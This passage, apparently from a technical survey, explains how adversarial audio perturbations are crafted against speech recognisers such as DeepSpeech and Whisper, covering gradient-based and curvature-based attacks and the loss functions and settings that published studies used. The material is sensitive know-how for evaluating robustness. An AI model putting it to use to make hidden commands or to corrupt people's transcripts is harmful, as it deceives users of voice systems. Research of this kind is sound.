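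CTC loss avoids the choice by adding up the probabilities of all the alignments, but a lower loss does not always bring the attack closer to success. A loss of zero would guarantee the target, because no other transcript would have any probability, but the attack can also succeed with a higher loss. In the two-frame recording from earlier, "a" has a probability of 0.4 in each frame and the blank has 0.6. Raising "a" to 0.51 in one frame makes greedy decoding output "a", with a CTC loss of 0.35. Raising it to 0.49 in both frames gives a lower loss, 0.30, but the output is still empty.

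Minimising the CTC loss can keep changing the audio for parts of the transcript that are already right. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the model already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but making the "A" more like an "A" also reduces the CTC loss, so they conclude that the resulting perturbation may not be minimal. Their improved loss stops rewarding changes to a frame once its target symbol is the most likely one. It also gives each frame its own constant c, so that one difficult character does not raise the constant for all the others. These changes lowered the average relative peak level from −31 to −38 dB, which more than halves the peak. Part of the gain may come from an easier goal, because the quieter examples are guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding.

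An encoder-decoder has no alignments to choose from, but the attacker still has to satisfy many conditions at once. Under greedy decoding, the output matches the target exactly only if each target token is the most likely one given the target tokens before it, and the end-of-transcript token is the most likely one after the last target token.

### How wrong the transcript must be

The smallest perturbation for an untargeted attack depends on which errors the tester counts. Under Biolková and Nguyen's basic definition, any change to the transcript counts, even a single letter. A stricter tester might require one wrong word after standardising the text, or a WER of at least 50%. Any perturbation that meets a stricter requirement of this kind also meets the looser ones, so tightening the requirement can't reduce the smallest size. Biolková and Nguyen attacked a recogniser without access to its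 gradients, using fixed limits on perturbation size and number of queries. Their success rate fell as they raised the required WER.

WER also increases in whole-word steps. One error in the ten-word sentence "but you know more about that than i do sir" gives a WER of 10%, whether the word is misspelt or replaced by a completely different one. A 50% threshold requires five errors in this sentence but only two in a three-word command, so the same threshold can be much harder to reach for some recordings than for others.

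Mistakes the recogniser makes without an attack need separate treatment. If the original recording has a WER of 20%, it meets a 10% threshold with no perturbation, so the smallest perturbation has size zero. Biolková and Nguyen avoid this by using only recordings that the model transcribes correctly. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* instead requires the WER to reach a threshold τ and to be at least γ higher than for the unperturbed recording. This definition also works when the model makes mistakes on the original recording, provided the tester reports both numbers.

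Some studies set no threshold. *GhostPrefix* (2026), which places an adversarial sound before the speech, reports the average WER for its untargeted attacks. This average measures damage but does not define which attacks succeeded, so it cannot be used to find the smallest successful perturbation. Targeted attacks in the study must produce an exact match, and a third mode counts any transcript that begins with a chosen phrase as a success.

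### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

In the linear example, an attacker might first change only the second sample and succeed with (0, −2.5), which proves that the smallest Euclidean norm is at most 2.5. Finding (−1.2, −1.6) lowers this upper bound to 2. The separate argument that the gap can never fall by more than five times the norm rules out anything smaller, which neither example does.

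For any model, the size of a successful perturbation is an upper bound on the true minimum for that recording, measure of size and definition of success. A lower bound requires proof that no perturbation up to a certain size works, which a failed search does not provide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares the two kinds of bound on small sets of handwritten digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the proven lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the upper bounds from an attack, and the true minimum could be anywhere in between.

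In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed perturbations that were provably the smallest possible for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They started from the results of a strong attack, then used a verification program to search for smaller perturbations until it proved that none existed. For the undefended network and the largest-sample norm, the program finished in 38 of 90 cases, where the proven minimum was on average about 12% smaller than the attack's result. Across their experiments, it was 30% or 40% smaller in many cases, because the attack had settled in a local minimum. Restarting the attack from random points did not help much, but a small first step towards the true minimum led it straight there.

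The speech studies described here contain no comparable proof, so their figures could be further from the minimum or closer to it. Scionis and colleagues run many different attacks on each image and keep the smallest successful perturbation. The same approach would work for recordings, since an extra attack can lower the upper bound but never raise it.

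## Attacks that follow the gradient

A first-order method uses only the gradient to decide how to change the audio. These methods differ in how many times they compute the gradient, from once to thousands of times, and in how they keep the perturbation small.

### One signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs a single gradient. For an untargeted attack, the update is

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇loss(x, y))

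where y is the correct transcript. The sign function reduces each slope to +1 or −1 (or 0 if the slope is exactly zero), so almost every sample moves by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. A targeted attacker uses the loss for the target phrase t and subtracts the step, which lowers that loss.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced FGSM for image classifiers and showed that it is exact for logistic regression, a linear model, meaning that no other perturbation with the same largest change increases the loss more. In the earlier two-sample example, FGSM lowers both samples by ε. This is the best direction for the largest-sample norm, so the attack succeeds at the true minimum, ε = 10/7.

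Speech recognisers are not linear enough for one gradient step to produce a chosen phrase. Carlini and Wagner measured the CTC loss for a target phrase along two straight paths away from a recording, one in the FGSM direction and one towards an adversarial example they had already found. The loss fell faster along the FGSM path at first but soon levelled off. Along the other path it kept falling until it dropped below 10, which was necessary for DeepSpeech to produce the target. At a loss of 10, the model gives the phrase a probability of 0.005%, so an attack can succeed long before the loss reaches zero. Carlini and Wagner attribute the nonlinearity to the frequency analysis and the recurrent layers. FGSM did cause untargeted errors, although iterative methods caused them with less distortion.

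*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested FGSM with random target phrases about as long as the true transcripts. The WER against the target stayed close to 100%, but DeepSpeech 2's WER against the true transcripts rose from 10.9% to 34.6% at ε = 0.001 (about 33 units on the 16-bit scale if the samples run from −1 to 1). The paper prints the update with a plus sign, but lowering the loss for the target, as its text describes, requires a minus sign.

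An attacker can also target part of an encoder-decoder's transcript. In *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition*, Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues (2020) suspected that summing the loss over all tokens dilutes the attack, and that a disruption at one point might make the decoder get the rest wrong. They first used the loss for a window of just a few tokens, but the errors stayed local, with the model transcribing "any gave christina a present and it was beautiful" as "any game christian out priasant and it was beautiful". Sliding the window along the transcript and adding up the normalised gradients spread the errors more widely. They changed the frequency features instead of the audio, and the exact audio cannot be recovered from those features, so their ε of 0.3 has no equivalent in decibels.

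### Many small steps inside a limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the signed step with a smaller size α and pulls the result back whenever it exceeds the limit:

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + α × sign(∇loss(xₖ, y)))

The projection P depends on the limit. If the limit is on the largest change to any sample, P clips every δᵢ to between −ε and ε. For a Euclidean limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, and P multiplies the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε. P also keeps every sample within the range of the file format. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used PGD to train image classifiers on altered images, and PGD has since become a standard test.

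PGD can get stuck. The curved boundary from earlier has G = 10 − 5u − 2v², where u is the distance moved towards the boundary and v is the distance moved sideways. With a Euclidean budget of 1.9, some perturbations succeed, such as u = 1.61 and v = 1. But the sideways slope is zero at v = 0, so an attack that starts from the original recording goes straight to u = 1.9 and stays there, with G still at 0.5. If the attack starts 0.01 to the side instead, each step increases v a little, and with a step size of 0.1 it succeeds after about 40 steps. Many attackers therefore start PGD from a random point within the limit.

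The number of steps also matters. Żelasko and colleagues used seven steps of ε/5. A sample needs five steps to reach the limit and ten to cross from one limit to the other, so one that starts in the wrong direction may not have enough steps left to correct this. They call the attack weak and expect that more iterations would bring the transcript closer to the target. On their Transformer, PGD at ε = 0.01 did less damage than FGSM, with a WER of 22.6% against 65.3%. Both attacks were lowering the loss for the target phrase, which does not necessarily maximize errors in the original transcript. When the researchers retrained the model without label smoothing, a training technique that discourages overconfident predictions, PGD did more damage than FGSM, with a WER of 58.6% against 22.2%.

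Olivier and Raj gave PGD more room in their Whisper attacks, with 200 steps of ε/10, enough to cross the permitted region ten times.

PGD works within a fixed perturbation limit, so finding a minimal perturbation means running it repeatedly with different limits. A binary search with ten rounds of 200 steps each takes 2,000 gradient computations per recording. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), which covers speaker recognition, states the problem of finding the smallest perturbation and then offers FGSM and PGD as solutions, although its formulas for both fix the limit, ε.

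### Choosing the step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame some of PGD's failures on its fixed step size. In their tests on image classifiers, the loss soon levelled off unless the steps were extremely small, and those did not give better results either. Extra iterations therefore did not necessarily make PGD a stronger attack. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (A-PGD), adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement:

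zₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + ηₖ × ∇loss(xₖ))

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(zₖ₊₁ − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁))

When the limit is on the perturbation's largest sample, the attacker again replaces the gradient with its signs. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. In a run of 100 iterations, A-PGD checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves η if the last check left η unchanged and the best loss has not improved since then. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far. If every check leads to a halving, η ends at ε/128.

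With A-PGD, the tester only has to choose the number of iterations. A longer run spends more time on large steps at the beginning, so its loss rises more slowly but ends higher. A 1,000-iteration run stopped after 100 iterations therefore reaches a lower loss than a run planned for 100. On 32 of 43 image classifiers, A-PGD did better than the best of six PGD variants when all of them used the standard classification loss.

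Adam, an optimiser that Kingma and Ba published in 2014 for training neural networks, adapts the step separately for each sample. It keeps a running average m of each slope g and another, s, of its square. With the usual settings,

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

s ← 0.999s + 0.001g²

δ ← δ − η × m̂/√ŝ

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Implementations also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. On the first step, m̂/√ŝ is +1 or −1 for every sample with a nonzero slope, so Adam begins with a signed step of size η, like FGSM. After that, a sample whose slope stays the same keeps moving by about η. If the slope keeps its size but changes sign at every step, the movement shrinks to about 5% of η, which damps oscillation. Adam is still a first-order method, because s averages squared slopes and no second derivatives are used.

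### The 2018 attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner used Adam to attack DeepSpeech. They first considered adding the relative peak level directly to the loss as a penalty, but with a largest-sample measure this kind of optimisation often oscillates around a solution. The penalty's gradient affects only the loudest sample. Once that sample gets quieter, another becomes the loudest, and the loss can push the first one back up. They therefore penalised the energy and put a separate limit τ on the relative peak level L(δ):

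minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × CTC-loss(x + δ, t) such that L(δ) ≤ τ

After each success, the attack lowers τ and continues from that perturbation. It changes the whole recording at once, whereas earlier work on hidden voice commands built its audio frame by frame. Adam ran for up to 5,000 iterations with a learning rate η of 10, so each iteration moved a sample by at most roughly 10 units on the 16-bit scale.

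Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten incorrect target phrases at random for each. The attack produced the exact phrase in all 1,000 cases. The perturbation's peak averaged −31 dB relative to the speech's peak, or about 3% of it, with a 95% interval from −15 dB (18%) to −45 dB (0.6%).

Each extra character in the target phrase raised the perturbation's level by about 0.1 dB. Longer original phrases made the attack easier and roughly offset this increase, although Carlini and Wagner could not confirm the offset with statistical significance. Generating one adversarial example took about an hour on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. Processing ten at once cut this to a few minutes each, but they then had to fine-tune every example separately.

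### A second stage with a fixed alignment

Carlini and Wagner's second stage replaces the CTC loss, which keeps rewarding changes to letters that are already right. The target is now a fixed alignment π, made up of the most likely symbol in each frame of a successful first-stage example. For frame i, with scores p, the new loss is

ℓᵢ = max(highest p among the other symbols − p(πᵢ), 0)

This is a margin loss, which measures how far the target symbol scores below the highest-scoring alternative and falls to zero once the target symbol scores highest. The paper's formula has the difference reversed, so the loss as printed would be zero while the target symbol scores lower and would grow once it scores highest, contrary to the paper's own description. Rony and colleagues give the version for images with the correct sign.

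In the two-frame recording from earlier, the attack fails when "a" has probability 0.49 in both frames and works when "a" has probability 0.51 in the first frame alone, yet the CTC loss is lower for the version that fails. The margin loss for the alignment "a blank" is 0.02 for the version that fails and zero for the version that works, so it ranks the two versions correctly.

The full second-stage problem is

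minimise ‖δ‖₂² + Σ cᵢℓᵢ such that L(δ) ≤ τ

Each character has its own weight cᵢ because some characters are harder to produce than others. The search starts from the first-stage perturbation. On the same 100 recordings, the average perturbation level fell to −38 dB, which reduces the peak by a factor of 2.2. For images, Carlini and Wagner had found that the choice of loss function could change the size of the perturbation by a factor of three or more.

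The quieter examples are guaranteed to work only with greedy decoding. Beam search adds up the probabilities of several alignments, so it can output another phrase even when π's token is the most probable one in every frame.

### Harder and easier targets

DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or 50 a second. Carlini and Wagner reached this rate with perturbations that had an average relative peak level of −18 dB. Only one alignment is possible at that rate, so they could use the margin loss without a first stage.

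The attack also produced the target transcriptions from five-second clips of classical music with no speech in them, but it needed 20,000 iterations and an average perturbation level of −20 dB.

Silence was the easiest target. With perturbations below −45 dB, Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech return an empty transcription for any phrase. Accepting any sequence of blanks and spaces worked slightly better than aiming for the empty phrase with the CTC loss. (The formula for the blanks-and-spaces loss has the same reversed sign.) They think the ease of silencing speech partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a sequence close to the target, while in a short recording the attacker has to create sounds that aren't there.

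Random noise too weak to affect ordinary recordings was enough to remove the target transcript from the minimal examples. The attack makes the perturbation as small as it can, so the examples end up close to the boundary, where a slight change in the wrong direction makes them fail. Carlini and Wagner also built examples that survive random noise at −30 dB by optimising over many random versions of the noise, which made the perturbation about 10 dB louder. Making examples that survive MP3 compression raised the perturbation by about 15 dB. MP3 has no useful derivative, so they computed the gradient as if compression left the audio unchanged. Their examples did not survive being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

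Even rounding errors inside the model can make an attack fail. Pizarro and colleagues attacked a CTC recogniser running in 32-bit arithmetic and produced the exact target transcript in all 100 cases. When they ran the same model in 16-bit arithmetic, only 17 of the 100 attacks still worked.

Later papers sometimes describe Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack inaccurately. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) says the attack has no fixed size limit and keeps updating the penalty weight, but the original paper describes lowering τ. The 2021 paper also gives the attack's results as SNRs between 30 and 40 dB, but the original figures of −31 and −38 dB are relative peak levels.

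### Moving the limit in both directions

The 2018 attack only ever lowers its limit. Researchers working on images have since developed minimum-norm attacks that also raise the limit when an attempt fails.

Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), from Rony and colleagues, handles the direction of the perturbation separately from its size. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Scale the gradient to length 1 and take a step of length α along it (against it for a targeted attack).
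2. Multiply the size ε by 1 − γ if the current example succeeds, or by 1 + γ if it fails.
3. Rescale the perturbation to a Euclidean norm of exactly ε.

At the end, DDN returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. It has no penalty weight to tune. In the linear example, the smallest successful perturbation has norm 2. With γ = 0.05 and a starting size of 1, ε first passes 2 after 15 increases, at 2.08. It then alternates between failures just below 2 and successes just above, and each success is 0.25% smaller than the last because 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. With as few as 100 iterations, DDN found perturbations on images about as small as those from Carlini and Wagner's image attack, which often needs thousands of iterations.

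DDN works only with the Euclidean norm. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) of Pintor and colleagues extends the idea to other norms, including the largest-sample norm. Until it finds a first success, FMN treats the model as linear and estimates the distance to the boundary:

ε = ‖δ‖ + G/‖∇G‖*

G is the score gap. The starred norm is the Euclidean norm of the slopes if the attacker is minimising the perturbation's Euclidean norm, and the sum of the slopes' absolute values if the attacker is minimising the perturbation's largest sample. In the linear example, this gives the exact answers, 10/5 = 2 and 10/7, on the first try. After the first success, FMN raises and lowers ε by a percentage, as DDN does, but it gradually reduces both the percentage and the step size, so the swings around the boundary get smaller. FMN also shrinks a perturbation only if its norm exceeds ε, whereas DDN always rescales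 the perturbation to a norm of exactly ε.

In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) rebuilt FMN so that testers can use any differentiable loss, a different optimiser, such as one with momentum, or another step-size schedule. An automatic search looks for the settings that give the smallest median perturbation. Testers must repeat this search for every new model.

ALMA, the attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, keeps the penalty but adjusts its weight μ during the run. The weight rises while the attack fails and falls once it succeeds. In a standard augmented Lagrangian method, μ approaches the multiplier at the solution, which is 0.4 in the linear example. ALMA updates μ at every iteration to save time. This made μ fluctuate, so ALMA uses a running average that keeps 90% of the old value. On one handwritten digit, averaging reduced the final norm from 2.13 to 1.71.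 ALMA also makes the penalty steeper if the attack has not succeeded and is barely making progress. It works with differentiable measures of size other than norms, and its image tests included a measure of visible colour difference.

### What speech requires

Researchers use FGSM, PGD and the Adam-based penalty attack on speech recognisers. None of the speech papers discussed here uses A-PGD, DDN, FMN or ALMA, and other speech papers seem to use them rarely, if at all.

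A-PGD would need little adaptation, because it only requires a loss, its gradient and a projection. The minimum-norm attacks would need more, because their test for success would have to use the decoded transcript instead of a single score gap. FMN's distance estimate also assumes that the loss reaches zero exactly at the boundary, which the CTC loss doesn't. The version by Mura and colleagues drops this estimate, so it could use the CTC loss and raise or lower ε based on the transcript.

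ALMA has one constraint and one weight, while a fixed alignment of a three-second recording in DeepSpeech has 150 constraints, one per frame. ALMA would have to estimate a multiplier for each frame, and these multipliers would serve a similar purpose to Carlini and Wagner's separate weights cᵢ.

The starting norm also needs to be chosen carefully. DDN starts at 1, which suits small images but can be too large for speech. With samples scaled from −1 to 1, the one-second speech clip used earlier has a norm of 5.8, so a perturbation at an SNR of 40 dB has a norm of 0.058. With γ = 0.05, shrinking the norm from 1 to 0.058 would take at least 56 iterations, more than half of a 100-iteration run.

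Encoder-decoders required another change. Olivier and Raj found that the original Carlini-Wagner attack had trouble fooling Whisper, mainly because the first token of the transcript was hard to change. They gave it extra weight:

loss = [(1 + λ)ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ]/(n + λ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss for token i of the target. With λ = 1, which worked well, the first token counts twice as much as any other. It probably matters so much because the loss for each later token assumes that the decoder has already written the target's earlier tokens. If the transcript starts with a different word, low losses further along are of little use.

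### How recent papers run the attacks

Pizarro and colleagues (2026) used the same objective as Carlini and Wagner's first stage, with an energy penalty and a peak limit. They based their code on Olivier and Raj's 2022 package. They ran 4,000 iterations per recording on four recognisers, each time with a different target phrase from the dataset. They also used the results as starting points for an attack that hides the perturbation under the speech. To get past a defence that switches between three number formats, they averaged the loss over all three so one perturbation would work in each.

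The published settings differ considerably:

| Study and model | Attack | Iterations | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, DeepSpeech | Adam with penalty | Up to 5,000 | Lowered after each success |
| Żelasko and colleagues, two recognisers | PGD | 7 | Fixed |
| Olivier and Raj, seven recognisers | PGD | 100 | Fixed |
| Olivier and Raj, seven recognisers | Carlini-Wagner | 5,000 | Lowered after success |
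| Olivier and Raj, Whisper | PGD | 200 | Fixed |
| Olivier and Raj, Whisper | Carlini-Wagner | 2,000 | Multiplied by 0.7 after success, up to 8 times |
| Pizarro and colleagues, four recognisers | Carlini-Wagner | 4,000 | Peak limit plus penalty |

An attack can find the minimum more precisely if it lowers the limit in smaller steps. In the Whisper attack, each limit is 3.1 dB below the previous one. If the attack succeeds at one limit and fails at the next, the smallest peak it could have reached may be anywhere in between, although the energy penalty can make the perturbation quieter than the limit requires. Żelasko and colleagues halve the limit in the first stage of their strongest targeted attack on DeepSpeech 2, so each step is 6 dB. The 5% changes in the DDN example above are each less than half a decibel.

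The Whisper schedule also stops lowering the limit after eight reductions, which take it from 0.1 to 0.0058, or about 189 units on the 16-bit scale. After that, only the energy penalty makes the perturbation quieter. Adam's learning rate is 0.01, so if it stays constant, a full step at the end of the run is larger than the limit. A smaller learning rate or a longer schedule might therefore produce quieter perturbations.

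Carlini and Wagner multiply the loss by the constant c, so a larger c favors success. In the Whisper paper, Olivier and Raj multiply the energy by c instead, so a larger c favors quietness. They set c to 0.25 for the two smallest model sizes and to 1 for the rest.

Some attacks have other goals besides keeping the perturbation small. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) starts with a peak limit of 2,000 units and lowers it over 2,000 iterations, then uses another 4,000 to make the result work in different simulated rooms. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) found that measures to make such an attack less noticeable also tended to make it more robust, but drastically increased computation.

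## Attacks that use curvature

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how quickly the slope changes. The Hessian is far too large to compute in full for a ten-second recording, so practical second-order attacks estimate it or use it without constructing it.

### Newton's step

Let g be the gradient of the loss for the target phrase at the current audio, and H the Hessian. After a small further change s, the loss is roughly

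loss + gᵀs + ½sᵀHs

The slope of this quadratic with respect to s is g + Hs. Setting it to zero gives Newton's step:

s = −H⁻¹g

Suppose the loss for two samples a and b is ½(100a² + b²), and the attacker starts at a = b = 1. The gradient is (100, 1), so gradient descent moves almost entirely along a. The step size has to stay below 0.02, or the value of a overshoots zero by more each time. With a step size of 0.01, b shrinks by 1% per step, so it takes about 460 steps to reach 0.01. Newton's method divides the slope along each axis by the curvature along that axis, which gives the step (−1, −1) and reaches the minimum in one step.

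Adam also rescales the update to each sample, but it treats the samples separately. The Hessian's off-diagonal entries describe how changing one sample alters the slope for another, which matters in speech because neighbouring samples feed into the same frame.

The penalty form, ½‖δ‖² + c × loss, has gradient δ + cg and Hessian I + cH, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the loss. If the loss is linear, H is zero and Newton's first step from δ = 0 is −cg. In the earlier linear example, with slopes (3, 4) and c = 0.4, that step is (−1.2, −1.6), which is the exact answer.

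### Where a recogniser's curvature comes from

Much of the curvature arises before the neural network. The logarithm of the energy at one frequency is 2 ln a, where a is the amplitude, so its slope is 2/a and its second derivative is −2/a². At an amplitude of 15, as in a quiet pause, the slope is 100 times as large as at 1,500, and the second derivative is 10,000 times as large. A quadratic approximation is therefore accurate over a much smaller range in pauses than in loud speech.

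Inside the network, curvature comes from smooth activation functions, such as those in Whisper, and from attention, which multiplies together vectors that both depend on the audio. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derive the Hessian of a score in a simple layered network. Each layer contributes

Bᵀ diag(F × σ″(z)) B

where B describes how the input changes the values z entering the layer's activation functions, F how the layer's outputs change the score, and σ″ is the activation function's second derivative.

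Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Their second derivative is zero except at an input of zero, where it is undefined. *Trust Region Based Adversarial Attack on Neural Networks* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) leaves the Hessian of the score gap out of its attack on networks made only of such units, because it is zero almost everywhere. The slope still changes when the input crosses from one linear piece to the next, but the Hessian cannot be used to predict that change. *SmoothHess* (2023) gets a usable Hessian by averaging the network's output over Gaussian noise around the input.

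Clipping and rounding cause similar problems. Whisper's feature code raises any value more than 80 dB below the loudest one to exactly 80 dB below it, so small changes to very faint sounds usually have no effect. Rounding samples to whole numbers makes the output constant between jumps. Attackers can avoid the rounding problem by optimising unrounded samples, rounding at the end and checking the transcript again.

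The loss adds curvature even when the scores are linear. For ReLU classifiers with the usual cross-entropy loss, this curvature is never negative away from the kinks, according to a result that Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020) cite in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*. CTC loss can have negative curvature, as the two-frame recording from earlier shows. Let each frame's score be the log-odds of "a" against the blank. With "a" at 0.4 in both frames, the Hessian of the loss for "a" with respect to the two scores is

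| | Score 1 | Score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | 0.006 | 0.141 |
| Score 2 | 0.141 | 0.006 |

The loss has negative curvature in the direction that raises one frame's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. The slope in that direction is zero because swapping the frames leaves the loss unchanged. Raising the first score by 1 and lowering the second by 1 cuts the loss from 0.45 to 0.34, and greedy decoding then outputs "a". The Hessian shows that favouring one frame helps, which can't be seen from the gradient alone.

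### When the curvature is negative

Newton's step goes to the point where the quadratic's slope is zero, which may be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle. In the earlier example with the curved boundary, G = 10 − 5u − 2v², the penalty objective with c = 0.4 has curvature 1 along u and −0.6 along v. The Hessian is indefinite because these curvatures have opposite signs. From u = 0, v = 0.01, Newton's step goes to u = 2, v = 0, the point that failed the curvature test. Gradient descent would have moved v away from zero.

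Damping replaces H with H + μI, which adds μ to the curvature in every direction. With μ = 1, the two curvatures become 2 and 0.4, and a step from the same start leads to u = 1, v = 0.025. The attack now moves sideways in the useful direction but covers only half the distance along u. A very large μ turns the step into a short gradient step.

A trust region limits how far the attacker relies on the quadratic. The attacker finds the best step within a radius, then divides the actual change by the predicted one. Yao and colleagues typically enlarge the radius if this ratio is above 0.9 and shrink it if the ratio is below 0.5. The best step is usually a damped Newton step with μ chosen to fit the radius. At exactly v = 0, the slope is zero, so damping alone cannot move the attack sideways, but an exact trust-region solution can follow the negative curvature.

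A line search keeps the direction and tries different step lengths until the objective falls enough. It fails if the direction leads uphill, as Newton's step does at u = 2, v = 0.01. When the Hessian is indefinite, a line search therefore needs damping or another correction.

### Why the full Hessian does not fit

Ten seconds of audio has 160,000 samples. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of samples, which is 25.6 billion entries, or about 102 GB at four bytes each. The Hessian is symmetric, but storing only half of it still takes 51 GB. For Whisper's 30-second segment, the full Hessian would take 922 GB.

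Computing the Hessian H is also slow. Each column takes about as much computation as another gradient, so the full matrix takes some 160,000 gradient computations. Solving Hs = −g directly then takes on the order of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and the attacker has to repeat all of this at the next step.

The Hessian is small for small images, taking 2.5 MB for a 28×28 digit from the MNIST dataset and 38 MB for a 32×32 colour picture from CIFAR-10. But a 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, almost as many as the ten-second recording, and its Hessian takes 91 GB. Results on pictures of this size are therefore a better guide to the resources that attacks on speech need than results on small ones.

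### L-BFGS and the first adversarial images

L-BFGS estimates curvature from steps the attack has already taken. If a step changes one sample by −1 and its slope by −100, the curvature there is about 100. In general, L-BFGS stores each recent step s with the change in gradient y that it caused. These pairs define a curvature estimate H that fits Hs ≈ y for the latest pair. L-BFGS combines the stored pairs with the current gradient to get an approximate Newton step without writing out H.

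Storing ten pairs means keeping 20 lists of 160,000 numbers, which takes about 13 MB. Each step needs one new gradient, plus any more that the line search requires. L-BFGS normally uses only pairs with positive curvature. This ensures that its steps always lead downhill, but it also means that its estimate cannot represent the negative curvature in the CTC example.

The box-constrained version, L-BFGS-B, also keeps each value within its own limits. For audio, those limits could include the file format's range and a cap on the perturbation's peak.

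Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the first adversarial images with box-constrained L-BFGS. To approximate the smallest perturbation r that produces a chosen label, they minimised a version of the penalty form:

c × |r| + loss(x + r, target)

with every pixel between 0 and 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the method with the squared Euclidean distance. Szegedy and colleagues searched over c, and noted that this would give the exact minimum if the loss were convex, which it generally is not for neural networks. They describe looking for the smallest c that succeeds, but because c multiplies the size here, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c that still works.

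On 64 pictures given to AlexNet, an early image network, the average distortion was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. On MNIST digits, a network with two hidden layers failed at an average distortion of about 0.06, but it still classified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise about 16 times stronger.

The earliest of these attacks, L-BFGS, was a second-order method that searched for a minimal perturbation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* points out that it found adversarial examples reliably but needed too much computation to run inside a training loop at the time. Later attacks, from FGSM to the speech attack by Carlini and Wagner, mostly relied on gradients alone, and published second-order attacks on speech recognisers seem to be rare.

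### Putting the error condition into the optimiser

L-BFGS-B handles limits on single samples but not a condition on the transcript, so the attacker still has to search over c. Sequential least squares programming (SLSQP) accepts general constraints. At each step, it approximates the objective with a quadratic and the constraints with linear functions, then solves the simpler problem. On the linear example, it finds (−1.2, −1.6) in one step.

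Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) include both optimisers in *Foolbox*, a toolbox for attacking image classifiers. Their SLSQP attack minimises the squared norm while holding the loss at a fixed value, so it doesn't need to search over c. The natural choice for that value is the loss at which the attack just succeeds.

For a speech recogniser, the constraint in SLSQP could be a threshold on the loss or a set of score gaps. With a fixed alignment, SLSQP would need a multiplier for every frame, as ALMA would. But the standard implementation stores half of a full estimated Hessian in eight-byte numbers, which again takes about 102 GB, so SLSQP suits small images or very short clips.

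### Using the Hessian without storing it

An attacker can multiply the Hessian by any direction v without knowing the table. Two gradients are enough:

Hv ≈ [∇loss(x + hv) − ∇loss(x)] / h

The attacker usually has the second gradient already, so each Hessian-vector product requires computing one more gradient. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) uses an exact version that requires the same order of computation as ordinary backpropagation.

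Krylov methods build an approximate Newton step from g, Hg, H(Hg) and so on, where each term takes one more product with H than the last. In the first example, g is (100, 1) and Hg is (10,000, 1). Newton's step is −1.01g + 0.01Hg, so a single product replaces the inverse. For larger problems, the number of products depends mainly on how many different curvatures matter. A few products are enough if the curvatures fall into a few clusters of similar values, but it can take hundreds if they are widely spread.

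Yao and colleagues used Lanczos, a Krylov method, to solve the trust-region problem for image classifiers with Swish units, a smooth relative of ReLU. They fixed the radius and compared attacks with and without the Hessian on CIFAR-10. AlexNet's accuracy after three iterations was 10.73% with the Hessian and 12.45% without it. After ten iterations, the figures were 0.44% and 0.46%. They found that the second-order version needed significantly more computation. Their reported speed-up of up to 37 times over the Carlini-Wagner image attack comes from the first-order version.

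Tsiligkaridis and Roberts avoid the inverse altogether. They look for the perturbation v within a size limit that maximises the quadratic gᵀv + ½vᵀHv. Their Frank-Wolfe method starts in the gradient's direction and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the quadratic's slope, g + Hv.
2. Find the point s within the limit that goes furthest along that slope. For a limit of ε on the largest change, this is ε × sign(g + Hv).
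3. Replace v with a weighted average of v and s, giving s a weight of 2/(2 + k) at iteration k, counting from zero.

The average always stays within the limit, so the method needs no projection and no step size. Three iterations require computing four gradients. The method did slightly better than ten-step PGD on image classifiers trained to resist attacks, but much worse on ordinary classifiers. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts attribute the worse result to the less regular loss of ordinary classifiers, which a quadratic approximates poorly.

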